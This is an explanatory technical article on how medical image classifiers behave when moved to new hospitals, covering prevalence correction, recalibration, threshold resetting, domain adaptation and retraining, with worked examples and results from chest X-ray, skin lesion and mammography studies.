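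For positive results, adding the saliency measure changed this AUROC by between −0.023 and +0.005, depending on the network and hospital. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011. The worst result came from DenseNet-121 on the Hanoi images, where the relationship had reversed: after the detector accounted for confidence, maps concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer in Hanoi. Refitting the detector with local labels didn't improve it for positive results at any hospital. It did help to find missed diseases at Stanford, with gains of 0.030 and 0.052, but Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital would do better to use those labels to reset its thresholds.

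The maps fail as a check partly because a false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so the map looks as plausible as it would for a real case. For DenseNet-121, the map is also not independent evidence, because its values over the whole image add up to the log odds of the score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The study tested only one way of summarising a map, and no radiologists judged the results, so it doesn't show whether doctors could make better use of heatmaps.

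The margin did somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69 for telling correct positive results from wrong ones. When the team kept only the half of the positive results with the largest margins, the share of false alarms fell by 6 to 14 percentage points at each hospital. For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, it fell from 56.6% to 42.1%.

A hospital can use the margin to decide which results a radiologist should check most carefully, but it shouldn't discard the low-margin ones. Judging by the counts, the less confident half of DenseNet-121's 1,160 positive results in Hanoi contained about 168 of the 504 correct ones. The margin is also useful only if the threshold is sensible. All but one of the Stanford patients with oedema scored below DenseNet-121's threshold, and those far below it would have looked like confident negatives, so it makes sense to reset the threshold before using the margin to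 select cases for review.

### Correcting for a different prevalence

If the two hospitals differ only in prevalence, a hospital can correct the scores without labelling any images. By Bayes' rule, the evidence in an image counts the same at both hospitals, so only the prior odds, π/(1 − π), the odds of disease before anyone looks at the image, have to change:

target odds = source odds × (target prior odds ÷ source prior odds)

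Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker addressed this problem in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* for classifiers trained on data with an unrealistic mix of cases, such as data from case-control studies.

The correction is large for the skin collections. In the default groups that Fogelberg and colleagues defined, melanomas make up 9.9% of the HAM images and 41.3% of the BCN images. The prior odds are 0.110 and 0.705, a ratio of 6.42. If a model trained on HAM gives a lesion a melanoma score of 0.30, the odds are 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. Multiplying by 6.42 gives odds of 2.75, which is a melanoma probability of 2.75/3.75 = 0.73 in the BCN group.

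A hospital can move the threshold instead of correcting every score. A threshold of 0.135 on the original scores gives the same decisions as 0.50 on the corrected scores. Correcting the scores and also moving the threshold would count the difference in prevalence twice.

The threshold itself should follow from how much harm each kind of error does. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed case. Flagging a patient whose probability of disease is p is worthwhile if p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, so the best threshold is

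τ = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If one missed melanoma is as bad as 19 unnecessary biopsies, the threshold τ is 0.05 at any prevalence, provided the scores are well calibrated. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau et al., 2023) recommends judging classifiers by expected cost, which weights errors in this way. In its tests on 30 medical image classification tasks, thresholds tuned on the development data did not carry over when prevalence changed.

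The correction is valid only if diseased images look the same at both hospitals and healthy images do too. That is doubtful for HAM and BCN, whose images differ even within a single diagnosis. So 0.73 illustrates the arithmetic but isn't a reliable probability of melanoma for a real patient in Barcelona.

The source prior in the formula is the prevalence in the data the network was trained on, which may differ from the prevalence at the source hospital. Developers often balance the classes in training because diseases are rare. If the developer of the skin classifier had trained it on equal numbers of melanomas and moles from HAM, the source prior odds would be 1, and a score of 0.30 would become 0.23 at BCN instead of 0.73.

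Giving diseased images extra weight in the loss has the same effect as adding more of them. A weight of w multiplies the prior odds by w. Chapagai and colleagues gave oedema images a weight of 8, so their networks should produce scores as if about 15% of patients had oedema, rather than the NIH's actual 2.2%. Because Stanford's prevalence is 16.8%, the right correction there would multiply the odds by about 1.1. Using the NIH's actual prevalence would multiply them by 8.9. A hospital should therefore ask the developer for the class weights and the mix of cases in training, as well as the prevalence.

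Ignoring the weights can distort scores badly even at the source. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* describes a model that reads electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The gap between the average score and the actual share of patients with the condition averaged 0.251 across the model's 12 outputs. Adding the log odds of the training prevalence to the log odds of each score reduced the gap to 0.014. This correction would be needed if the model scored patients as if half of them had the condition.

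### Estimating the prevalence without labels

A hospital that doesn't know its own prevalence can try to work it out from the share of patients that the model flags. That share, q, consists of true positives and false positives:

q = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Solving for the prevalence gives

π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The TPR and FPR come from labelled images at the source. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia model that was trained when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia and flags 5% of patients a few months later. They suspect that the real prevalence is higher than 5%. For example, if the model has a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.0004 (invented figures that would make it flag 0.1% of patients at the original prevalence), the formula gives an estimate of 8.3%. Lipton et al. prove that the estimate approaches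 the true value as the number of images grows, even for an inaccurate classifier, if diseased and healthy images look the same as before.

The formula can fail even when that condition holds. If the TPR is only slightly higher than the FPR, small errors in q become large errors in the estimate, and if the two are equal, the formula gives no estimate. For classifiers with several diagnoses, Lipton and colleagues replace the two rates with a table of how often the model confuses each diagnosis with each of the others. Every diagnosis at the target must then appear in the training data. A HAM10000 classifier therefore can't be used to estimate the mix of diagnoses in Barcelona, where some patients have squamous cell carcinoma, which is missing from HAM10000.

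When the images do change, the prevalence estimate can be far off, as it was for MedSigLIP, one of the models that Akhtar and colleagues tested. At the threshold chosen on TBX11K, its TPR was 0.950 and its FPR 0.522. On new images from the same collection, it flagged about 56% of patients, which gives an estimated prevalence of 9%, reasonably close to the true 11%. On VinDr-CXR it flagged about 60%, which gives an estimate of 18%, compared with a true prevalence of 5.5%. The estimate was too high because the FPR had risen by 6 percentage points, and the formula counts the extra false positives as disease.

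The estimated prevalence can also be far too low. DenseNet-121 found only one of the Stanford patients with oedema. If it produced false positives no more often there than at the NIH, the formula would put the prevalence of oedema below 0.4%, when it was 16.8%. The correction would then lower the model's scores, even though it already missed nearly every patient with oedema.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares this approach with one that Saerens and colleagues introduced. Their method starts with the source prevalence, corrects every score, takes the average corrected score as the new prevalence, and repeats until the prevalence stops changing. It uses more of the information in the scores than a yes-or-no count does, but it needs a well-calibrated model because it treats the scores as true probabilities.

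Godau and colleagues are more optimistic in *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025). They report accurate and reliable prevalence estimates across their 30 tasks and use them to adjust classifiers without new labels. Their results concern changes in prevalence, though, and an estimate from flagged patients can't reveal other changes. A hospital should compare the estimate with another source, such as its own discharge diagnoses or pathology records. Matching the target's scores to the source's without labels requires the opposite assumption, that prevalence is about the same at both hospitals, as *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* states.

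### Recalibrating with labelled images

If more than prevalence has changed, the hospital needs labels. In the table, z is the log odds of a score.

| Method | What it does | What it needs | What it leaves uncorrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence correction | Adds a constant to z | Both prevalences, no local labels | Any change in the images or labels |
| Temperature scaling | Divides z by a number T | Labelled images, often from the source | Scores that are all too high or all too low |
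| Platt scaling | Replaces z with a·z + b | Labelled target images, diseased and healthy | Poor ranking |
| New threshold | Moves only the cut-off | Labelled target images, mostly diseased ones if the aim is a set sensitivity | Poor ranking and wrong probabilities |

None of these methods changes the order of the scores, as long as T and a are positive, so none of them changes AUROC.

Temperature scaling is popular because it fits only one number, the temperature T. A T above 1 moves scores toward 0.50 and a T below 1 moves them away, but a score of exactly 0.50 does not change. Temperature scaling is therefore unsuitable for correcting a change in prevalence, which moves all the log odds in the same direction. In *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration*, malignant cases made up 26% of the development group and 48% of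 the test group, so a temperature fitted to the first group did not suit the second. Correcting for the new prevalence reduced the calibration error.

*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (Zhang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested what temperature scaling does when a model moves to another hospital. The researchers trained two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on 191,027 CheXpert images to detect a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs. They fitted the temperature, T, for each network and finding on 202 CheXpert validation images, then applied it unchanged to MIMIC-CXR images. All four values of T were below 1 (0.746 to 0.820). The table shows the networks' average confidence in their wrong answers on MIMIC-CXR.

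| | Before scaling | After scaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, collapsed lung | 0.833 | 0.864 |
| ResNet-50, fluid | 0.721 | 0.764 |
| DenseNet-121, collapsed lung | 0.791 | 0.819 |
| DenseNet-121, fluid | 0.702 | 0.741 |

Confidence in wrong answers necessarily rose in all four cases, because a T below 1 makes a network more confident in every answer, right or wrong. For example, a T of 0.746 turns a score of 0.70 into 0.76. The extra confidence hardly changed the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies. For ResNet-50 and fluid, it was 0.181 both before and after scaling.

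The values of T may also have been unreliable from the start. Only 3.5% of the 202 CheXpert validation images, about seven patients, showed a collapsed lung. Zhang and colleagues had also used these images to choose between versions of each network. A hospital that receives a model described as "calibrated" should ask where it was calibrated and on how many patients with the disease.

Platt scaling can correct a general rise or fall in the scores because it has the constant b. In the electrocardiogram study, Platt scaling with local labels did about as well as the label-free prevalence correction for most outputs, and better where local prevalence differed most from training prevalence. For the output that detects weak pumping of the heart, the average score was too high by 0.238 before correction, by 0.056 after the prevalence correction and by almost nothing after Platt scaling. A hospital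 without local labels can instead fit a and b on the source's labelled images, reweighted to match the target's prevalence. Godau and colleagues compared this method with temperature scaling. It still assumes that the images themselves haven't changed.

Choosing a new threshold from local cases is the simplest remedy for a hospital that needs only a yes or no from the model. Suppose the hospital wants a sensitivity of 0.90 and has 50 diseased patients. It sorts their scores and sets the threshold at the fifth lowest, so that the model flags the 45 patients who score above it. The true sensitivity will then probably lie between about 0.81 and 0.97, because another 50 patients would have given a different threshold. With 139 diseased patients, the margin of error shrinks to about 0.05.

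The cases used to set the threshold can't also show how well it works. *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* sensibly recommends that a new site first freeze the network and the image preparation, then recalibrate on one group of patients, choose the threshold for a sensitivity fixed in advance, and test once on held-out patients. *TRUST* (2026) did much the same with a breast cancer screening model, choosing the threshold on 20% of the target's images and testing it on the other 80%. A fifth may be too little for a small hospital; of the 720 Stanford X-rays, it would include only about 24 patients with oedema.

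Rafferty and Rajan, in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, kept the source thresholds in their tests because they think hospitals can rarely recalibrate them. That may be true of many hospitals, especially where the vendor controls the threshold, but the obstacle isn't technical. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes two screening services that reset a model's thresholds about two weeks after starting to run it on new patients. Before the reset, the model would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the human first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. With the new thresholds, the model's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

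The recall rate is a good early warning because it is available immediately and needs no labels. But raising a threshold to lower the recall rate can only reduce sensitivity or leave it unchanged. The services would have to wait until cancers were confirmed to find out how many more the new thresholds missed.

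## Adapting with unlabelled images

Resetting a threshold on local cases requires labels, which some hospitals can't get soon. A dermatology clinic can export thousands of dermoscopic images in an afternoon, but it has biopsy results only for the lesions that worried a doctor. An X-ray department may have a huge archive but no radiologist with time to reread it. Unsupervised domain adaptation is an attempt to use such images by training a network on labelled source images and unlabelled target images together.

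This requires the source images, so the developer usually has to do the training. A hospital that has only the finished model can still adjust it with its own images, and one that sees only the model's scores can rescale them. These methods are all meant for acquisition shift and can't correct a labelling shift, because unlabelled images don't show how local doctors would label them.

### Making the features match

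A classifier's last layer learned its weights from the feature vectors of source images. If a different camera changes the target's feature vectors, those weights may no longer suit them. Most adaptation methods therefore train the network so that images from both hospitals produce similar features. They add a term to the loss:

loss = diagnosis loss on source images + λ × distance between source and target features

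The number λ sets how much the distance counts.

Moment matching calculates the distance from averages over the images. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs a similarity function k. One example is k(a, b) = exp(−|a − b|²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. Then

MMD² = mean k(s, s′) + mean k(t, t′) − 2 × mean k(s, t)

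where s and s′ are the feature vectors of source images, and t and t′ those of target images. If images from different hospitals are as similar on average as images from the same hospital, the MMD is 0. Another method, Deep CORAL, compares how the features vary together at each hospital.

Domain-adversarial training, known as DANN, replaces the formula with the same kind of adversarial training as the corrections for age and sex gaps, except that the second network guesses the hospital. The feature network tries to lower

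diagnosis loss − λ × hospital loss

where the hospital loss measures how badly the second network guesses. In practice, training works backwards from the loss to find how each weight should change, and DANN multiplies that signal by −λ where it passes from the hospital-guessing network into the feature network.

Hossain, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection*, use the standard schedule for λ, in which p is the share of training completed:

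λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

λ starts at 0, so that the network can first learn something about the disease, and reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through. This schedule doesn't guarantee stable results. In a transfer from the NIH collection to CheXpert, *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) reports that DANN's AUROC on the target rose early and then fell as λ grew, while Deep CORAL was steadier.

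### Eight methods on skin lesions

In *Mitigating the Influence of Domain Shift in Skin Lesion Classification*, Chamarthi, Fogelberg and colleagues compared eight methods for adapting a network from the HAM default group to the ten other groups, which were defined by collection, age and body site. They averaged results over five random seeds. The table compares the unadapted network with DANN and with whichever of the eight methods had the highest AUPRC in each group. The chance level for AUPRC is the proportion of melanomas in the group.

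| Target group | Chance AUPRC | AUPRC, unadapted | AUPRC, DANN | AUPRC, best of eight | AUROC, unadapted | AUROC, DANN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAM, 30 and under | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| HAM, head and neck | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| HAM, palms and soles | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| BCN, default | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
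| BCN, 30 and under | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| BCN, head and neck | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| BCN, palms and soles | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| MSK, default | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| MSK, 30 and under | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| MSK, head and neck | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The unadapted network was barely better than chance on the MSK default group, with an AUPRC of 0.34 against a chance level of 0.31. The best method raised the AUPRC to 0.47, with an AUROC of 0.64, which is still too low for clinical use. The gain on the BCN default group was larger, and more reliable because that group has 1,918 melanoma images.

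Three adversarial methods, DANN, ADDA and BSP, improved AUPRC in all ten groups. For the young MSK patients, however, the gains were only 0.02 to 0.03, no larger than the variation between runs, and none of the eight methods raised AUROC.

In an earlier test of DANN alone, Fogelberg and colleagues found that it raised AUROC in eight of the ten groups but not for young HAM or young MSK patients. They suggested this might be because children's melanomas look different. But about 15% of the young BCN patients were also minors, and DANN helped in that group. The later benchmark by Chamarthi and colleagues found a gain for the young HAM patients too. That group has only 25 melanoma images, so a few of them could reverse the result. Chamarthi and colleagues also trained differently, with equal numbers of melanomas and moles in each batch.

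A more serious doubt is that they trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and reported the best epoch for each fold of the data, without saying which images they used to choose it. If they used the target's labels, the scores are too optimistic for a hospital that has none. The unadapted network may have had the same advantage, but choosing the best epoch helps a method more when its results rise and fall during training.

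### Choosing a model without labels

Hossain and colleagues tested DANN on pneumonia in five chest X-ray collections, using each as the source for every other, which gives 20 transfers. Average AUROC was 0.830 for networks trained only on the source and 0.866 with DANN. The DANN average uses the highest AUROC that each network reached on the target's test images during training, and the team warns that it doesn't estimate performance in use. They describe choosing the best result this way only for the adapted networks, so part of the 0.036 gain may come from that choice.

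Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, measured what a hospital loses when it has to choose a model without target labels. They trained more than 80,000 models with ten adaptation methods on brain scans, retinal images and chest X-rays, and tried 13 ways of making this choice. Some use the model's error on source images, and others use how confident or varied its predictions are on target images.

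The table gives balanced accuracy, in per cent, for the four chest X-ray transfers. RSNA is a set of NIH images that radiologists relabelled for a pneumonia competition, and the children's X-rays are the Guangzhou collection. LDD is a public lung disease dataset, and CRD is the COVID-19 Radiography database.

| Transfer | Chosen without labels | Average of the chosen models' predictions | Chosen with 5% of the target's validation images labelled | Best model available |
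| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSNA to children | 79.1 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 89.7 |
| Children to RSNA | 75.4 | 74.4 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
| LDD to CRD | 81.8 | 81.3 | 82.2 | 83.5 |
| CRD to LDD | 74.9 | 55.1 | 80.5 | 82.9 |

Choosing without labels lowered performance by an average of 6.4 points over all 11 transfers. This figure is optimistic because the first column shows the best of the 13 ways for each transfer, and identifying the best one requires labels. The gap for the transfer from adults to children also appeared with three other network designs, at 6.1 to 8.3 points.

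No method of choosing among the adapted models was reliable. On a transfer between two kinds of retinal image, one selection method ranked the models from one adaptation method almost correctly (a rank correlation of 0.88) but tended to rank those from another in reverse order (−0.42). When Xiong and colleagues pooled models from all the adaptation methods, most of the correlations were weak or negative. Averaging the predictions of the chosen models avoids relying on a single model, but poor models can ruin the average, as they did in the transfer from CRD to LDD.

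Labelling a few images helped more consistently than using only unlabelled ones. The amount of labelling depends on the size of the collection, and 1% of RSNA is more than 260 images. A hospital that adapts its model without labels will probably still need some labelled images to choose a model, and others from different patients to test it.

It may be easier to choose the source collection in advance. Hossain and colleagues used the features of a fixed network to score how clearly pneumonia and normal images separate in each collection. Collections with more overlap between the two were better sources. CheXpert was the best, and the children's collection, where the two separate most clearly, was the worst. The correlation between separation and quality as a source was −0.92, but it comes from only five collections. A hospital would need only the source's labels to use this rule. The team's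 other rule, which predicts which direction of transfer works better, also needs the target's labels.

*A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Musa, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) covered 50 studies and reported gains of 5% to 15% from domain adaptation and from transfer learning, which reuses a trained network for a new task. It found no support for these gains from external validation.

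### When disease rates differ

Matching the features can also do harm. The usual theoretical justification is an upper limit on the error at the target:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance between the hospitals' features + C

Here C is the lowest combined error that any single classifier using these features could achieve at the two hospitals. The formula leaves out a term for sampling error. Adaptation shrinks the source error and the distance, but it can increase C.

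Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show this with an example in which each image is a single number, x. At the source, x lies between −1 and 0, and the patients above −0.5 are ill. At the target, x lies between 1 and 2, and the patients below 1.5 are ill. The rule "ill if x is between −0.5 and 1.5" is right for everyone. Adding 1 to every source value and subtracting 1 from every target value makes the two distributions match perfectly, with both running evenly from 0 to 1. But the ill patients are now the upper half at the source and the lower half at the target. Whatever a classifier decides about a shifted value, it is wrong at one of the hospitals, so the two error rates add up to 1.

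Half the patients are ill at both hospitals in that example. If the prevalence differs, perfect matching causes errors even when nothing is reversed. Identical features produce identical scores, so the model flags the same share of patients, q, at both hospitals. If q differs from a hospital's prevalence, the model must be wrong about at least that many patients. With prevalences π_S and π_T at source and target,

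source error + target error ≥ |q − π_S| + |q − π_T| ≥ |π_T − π_S|

For the HAM and BCN default groups, this is 0.413 − 0.099 = 0.31. Melanomas make up 41.3% of the Barcelona images, but a model that made no errors on HAM would flag only 9.9% of those images, so it would miss at least 76% of the melanomas.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a more general limit based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two hospitals' label distributions. For HAM and BCN that limit is only about 0.05, so the simple count is more informative here. The general result also covers imperfect matching, where the combined error increases as the match improves.

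Class-balanced batches change the minimum because half the source lesions used in training are then melanomas. If only the source batches are balanced, and the source error is measured on them, the minimum for the BCN default group falls from 0.31 to 0.50 − 0.413 = 0.09. For the groups of young patients, where 4% to 8% of lesions are melanomas, it rises from 0.02–0.05 to 0.42–0.46. A perfectly matched model that did well on the balanced source would flag about half of these young patients, almost all of them wrongly. Balancing the target batches as well would remove the problem, but that requires labels the hospital does not have.

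This limit applies to decisions at a common threshold, so it is compatible with the AUPRC and AUROC gains in the skin benchmark. Suppose the scores have the same distribution at two hospitals, but the ill patients are the top 10% at one and the top 41% at the other. AUROC is then 1 at both, yet no single threshold suits both. An adapted model may therefore rank lesions better and still need a new threshold. The problem hardly arose in the pneumonia experiments, because three of the five collections had equal numbers of normal and pneumonia images. With a balanced source and a hospital at the NIH's pneumonia prevalence of 1.2%, the minimum would be 0.49.

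Zhao and colleagues conclude that adaptation should align the disease rates as well. A hospital that knows its prevalence from pathology records can ask the developer to draw source batches with the same mix. The features of each diagnosis still have to match, and nobody can check that without labels.

### Adjusting the model as images arrive

Test-time adaptation needs only the finished model and a stream of local images. It usually works on the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. For each internal value a, such a layer computes

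γ × (a − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that value over the training images, and γ and β are learned. If a new machine makes every image darker, μ and σ no longer fit. A method called AdaBN recalculates them from the hospital's own images and leaves everything else alone.

TENT also changes γ and β to make the model more confident. It minimises the entropy of each score, −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s), which is highest at 0.50 and falls to 0 at 0 and 1. This can also make the model more confident in wrong answers, and for a rare disease the easiest way to become confident is to call everyone healthy.

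*Leveraging Pathology Co-occurrence for Test-Time Adaptation in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoWA and compares it with these methods on six transfers. CoWA resembles TENT but gives less weight to images with an unusual combination of predicted findings. The table gives the mean AUROC over the five or six findings available for each transfer.

| Transfer | Unadapted | AdaBN | TENT | CoWA |
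| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR | 0.667 | 0.681 | 0.676 | 0.684 |
| CheXpert to VinDr-CXR | 0.805 | 0.846 | 0.744 | 0.856 |
| CheXpert to NIH | 0.646 | 0.670 | 0.540 | 0.668 |
| NIH to MIMIC-CXR | 0.642 | 0.636 | 0.610 | 0.655 |
| NIH to VinDr-CXR | 0.806 | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| NIH to CheXpert | 0.760 | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.779 |

AdaBN improved the mean in five of the six transfers, while TENT lowered it in three and brought the CheXpert model close to chance on NIH images. But the mean can improve even when the model does much worse on one finding. When the NIH model moved to CheXpert, AdaBN raised the mean slightly but lowered the AUROC for a collapsed lung from 0.712 to 0.567.

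CoWA improved the mean every time, and Jeong and colleagues say that it alone avoided severe drops. However, its AUROC for a collapsed lung on CheXpert also fell, from 0.712 to 0.661. The comparison probably favours CoWA, because the team tried a range of settings for it but used published settings for the other methods. They don't say which images they used to choose CoWA's settings. With a different measure of how unusual a combination is, CoWA's AUROC for the move from NIH to MIMIC-CXR dropped from 0.655 to about 0.51, well below the 0.642 without adaptation.

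AdaBN therefore looks like the safest of the three to try, but its new μ and σ reflect the recent patients as well as the machine. Jeong and colleagues processed images in batches of 64, and μ and σ calculated from 64 consecutive intensive care X-rays would make severe illness the baseline. A larger sample from the whole department should reduce this problem. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 methods on seven kinds of image, including dermoscopy and chest X-rays, but the task was to outline structures, so the results may not carry over to diagnosis.

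### Aligning the scores

Score alignment adjusts a model's output without changing the network. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes the method for breast cancer screening. It collects the model's scores on a reference set from the original scanner and on unlabelled images from the new one, then replaces each new score with the reference score at the same percentile. For example, a score higher than 98% of the scores on the new scanner becomes the score that was higher than 98% of those on the old one. The order of the patients doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same.

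The team set the model's threshold where sensitivity equalled specificity on images from a Hologic scanner, then tested the model on three other makes. On an IMS Giotto scanner, alignment raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) from 0.295 to 0.651. The index hardly changed on a Siemens scanner (0.599 to 0.594) or a GE scanner (0.644 to 0.640), although alignment did bring sensitivity and specificity back into balance. The Giotto images came from Hungary and the others from the UK, so the patients may have differed as well as the scanners. About 250 unlabelled cases were enough for good results.

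Alignment assumes that AUROC has not dropped at the target hospital and that the disease is about equally common at both sites. If prevalence differs, alignment can harm a model that needed no correction. Suppose the hypothetical model from the threshold example, which has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.84 at the source, is moved to a hospital where the images look the same but 20% of patients are ill, compared with 10% at the source.

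| | Source | Target, scores left alone | Target, scores aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients flagged | 23% | 30% | 23% |
| Sensitivity | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Specificity | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Ill patients missed per 1,000 examined | 16 | 32 | 49 |

When disease is more common at the target hospital, more images get high scores. Alignment lowers these scores as if the scanner had caused them, whereas correcting for the higher prevalence would raise them. The resulting loss of accuracy is greater for a better model. If 10% of patients are ill at the source and 20% at the target, a model that made no mistakes at the source would, after alignment, flag 10% of target patients and miss half of the ill ones.

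This weakness barely shows in screening, because cancer is so rare there that it hardly affects the distribution of scores. If the prevalence in the same example doubled from 2% to 4%, alignment would lower sensitivity only from 0.84 to 0.83. In the mammography study, 1.8% to 2.5% of the images at each site showed cancer, so its good results are weak evidence that alignment would work at a hospital where a third of the X-rays show pneumonia.

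If the target's prevalence is known, the hospital can resample the reference set to match it before aligning, as the mammography team recommends. The team also simulated a software update that sharpened the images, and realigned the scores every week using the previous two weeks' cases. This quickly restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity. In a chest X-ray department, the same routine would lower the pneumonia scores every winter, when cases rise. The department would do better to align once after each change of scanner or software, with a reference set from the same season.

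## Retraining with labelled images

Unlike unlabelled images, labelled images from the target hospital show a network how that hospital's doctors would diagnose patients. Retraining on them can also improve a poor ranking of images, which changing the threshold can't do. The table orders the options roughly by the number of labelled images they need.

| Option | What changes | What else it needs | Effect at the source hospital |
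| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refit the last layer | About 1,000 weights per finding | Nothing | None, if each hospital keeps its own last layer |
| Fine-tune the whole network | Millions of weights | A graphics processor | Performance may fall |
| Mix local images into the original training set | All weights | The source images | Usually small while source images dominate |
| Train across several hospitals from the start | All weights | Labelled images at every hospital | Small gains or losses |

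### Refitting the last layer

A hospital can fit new last-layer weights w and a new constant b on its own labelled images, keeping the rest of the network unchanged. It runs each image through the network once and stores the features. The fitting then takes minutes on an ordinary computer. The new layer can also include a diagnosis that the source lacked, such as squamous cell carcinoma for a network trained on HAM10000.

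With 1,024 features, the layer has enough freedom to fit almost any set of a few hundred images perfectly, including their labelling errors. A common precaution is to penalise any departure from the source weights w₀ by minimising

loss on local images + α × |w − w₀|²

where a larger α keeps the layer closer to the original. Platt scaling is an even more cautious version, since it adjusts only two numbers.

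In September 2026, Nazim-E-Alam, a researcher in Bangladesh, tested how well Platt scaling works with few labels. *Pediatric CXR Model Ranks Abroad, Frozen Threshold Barely Fires*, an article by the medical imaging software company PYCAD, describes the study. Nazim-E-Alam trained a pneumonia classifier on 5,824 children's X-rays from Guangzhou, froze its threshold, and tested the classifier on 3,257 X-rays from Bangladesh and 1,077 from Vietnam.

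| | Guangzhou | Bangladesh | Vietnam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.976 | 0.798 | 0.742 |
| Sensitivity at the frozen threshold | 95.1% | 6.2% | 0% |

The frozen threshold was 0.9999728, the highest value that caught at least 90% of the pneumonia cases in a set of Guangzhou images. A child in Bangladesh with a score of 0.999 would count as healthy. A lower threshold, also chosen on Guangzhou images, raised sensitivity to 69.0% in Bangladesh but only 15.9% in Vietnam, so the extreme threshold explained only part of the low sensitivity.

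Platt scaling on 163 labelled images from Bangladesh, 5% of the collection, raised sensitivity on the remaining images to 88.3% but lowered specificity from 99.9% to 47.9%. The classifier then flagged 78.5% of children, with 14.1 false alarms per 100 examinations. These figures imply that about 73% of the children had pneumonia. At a clinic where 10% of children had pneumonia, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 47 false alarms per 100 examinations, and only 16% of flags would be correct.

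When Nazim-E-Alam repeated the fit 200 times with different sets of 163 images, sensitivity recovered consistently but specificity varied widely. One reason may be that each set would have included only about 44 healthy children. A hospital that can label only a few images should therefore include enough from both healthy and diseased patients.

AUROC stayed at about 0.80 because Platt scaling doesn't change how the classifier ranks images. Some of that ranking may depend on features outside the lungs, and recalibration can't remove that dependence. The classifier still had an AUROC of 0.719 on images that showed only the background and 0.667 on images that showed only the border.

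Kunwor and colleagues refitted the whole last layer with few labels. They used SCIN, the collection of patients' photographs, and fitted a classifier on ten images from each of its seven broad categories, 70 in all. They compared it with a classifier fitted on about 4,500 images. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which chance is 0.14.

| Network | 70 labelled images | About 4,500 labelled images |
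| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on skin cancer | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| DermLIP | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| MONET | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| DINOv3 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

More labels should not make a well-fitted classifier worse. The team used the same settings for every fit without tuning them, so the larger fits probably fell short of what is possible with 4,500 labels. The result still suggests that a clinic can get most of the benefit of refitting the last layer from a few labels, if the network's features suit its patients. But the best score, 0.41, is far too low for clinical use, and the categories are as broad as "infectious". Even ten examples can take a long time to collect. If a category makes up 1% of a clinic's cases, the clinic will need to go through about 1,000 cases to find ten.

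### Fine-tuning the whole network

If the features themselves are poor, the hospital has to change the layers that produce them. Fine-tuning does this by continuing training from the source weights on local images, usually in small steps, until performance on a separate set of local patients stops improving. The final test needs a third set of patients.

A few hundred labelled images may not be enough. Fine-tuning the last block of layers in the Guangzhou classifier on 326 images from Bangladesh gave no better AUROC than Platt scaling, so it did not improve the ranking.

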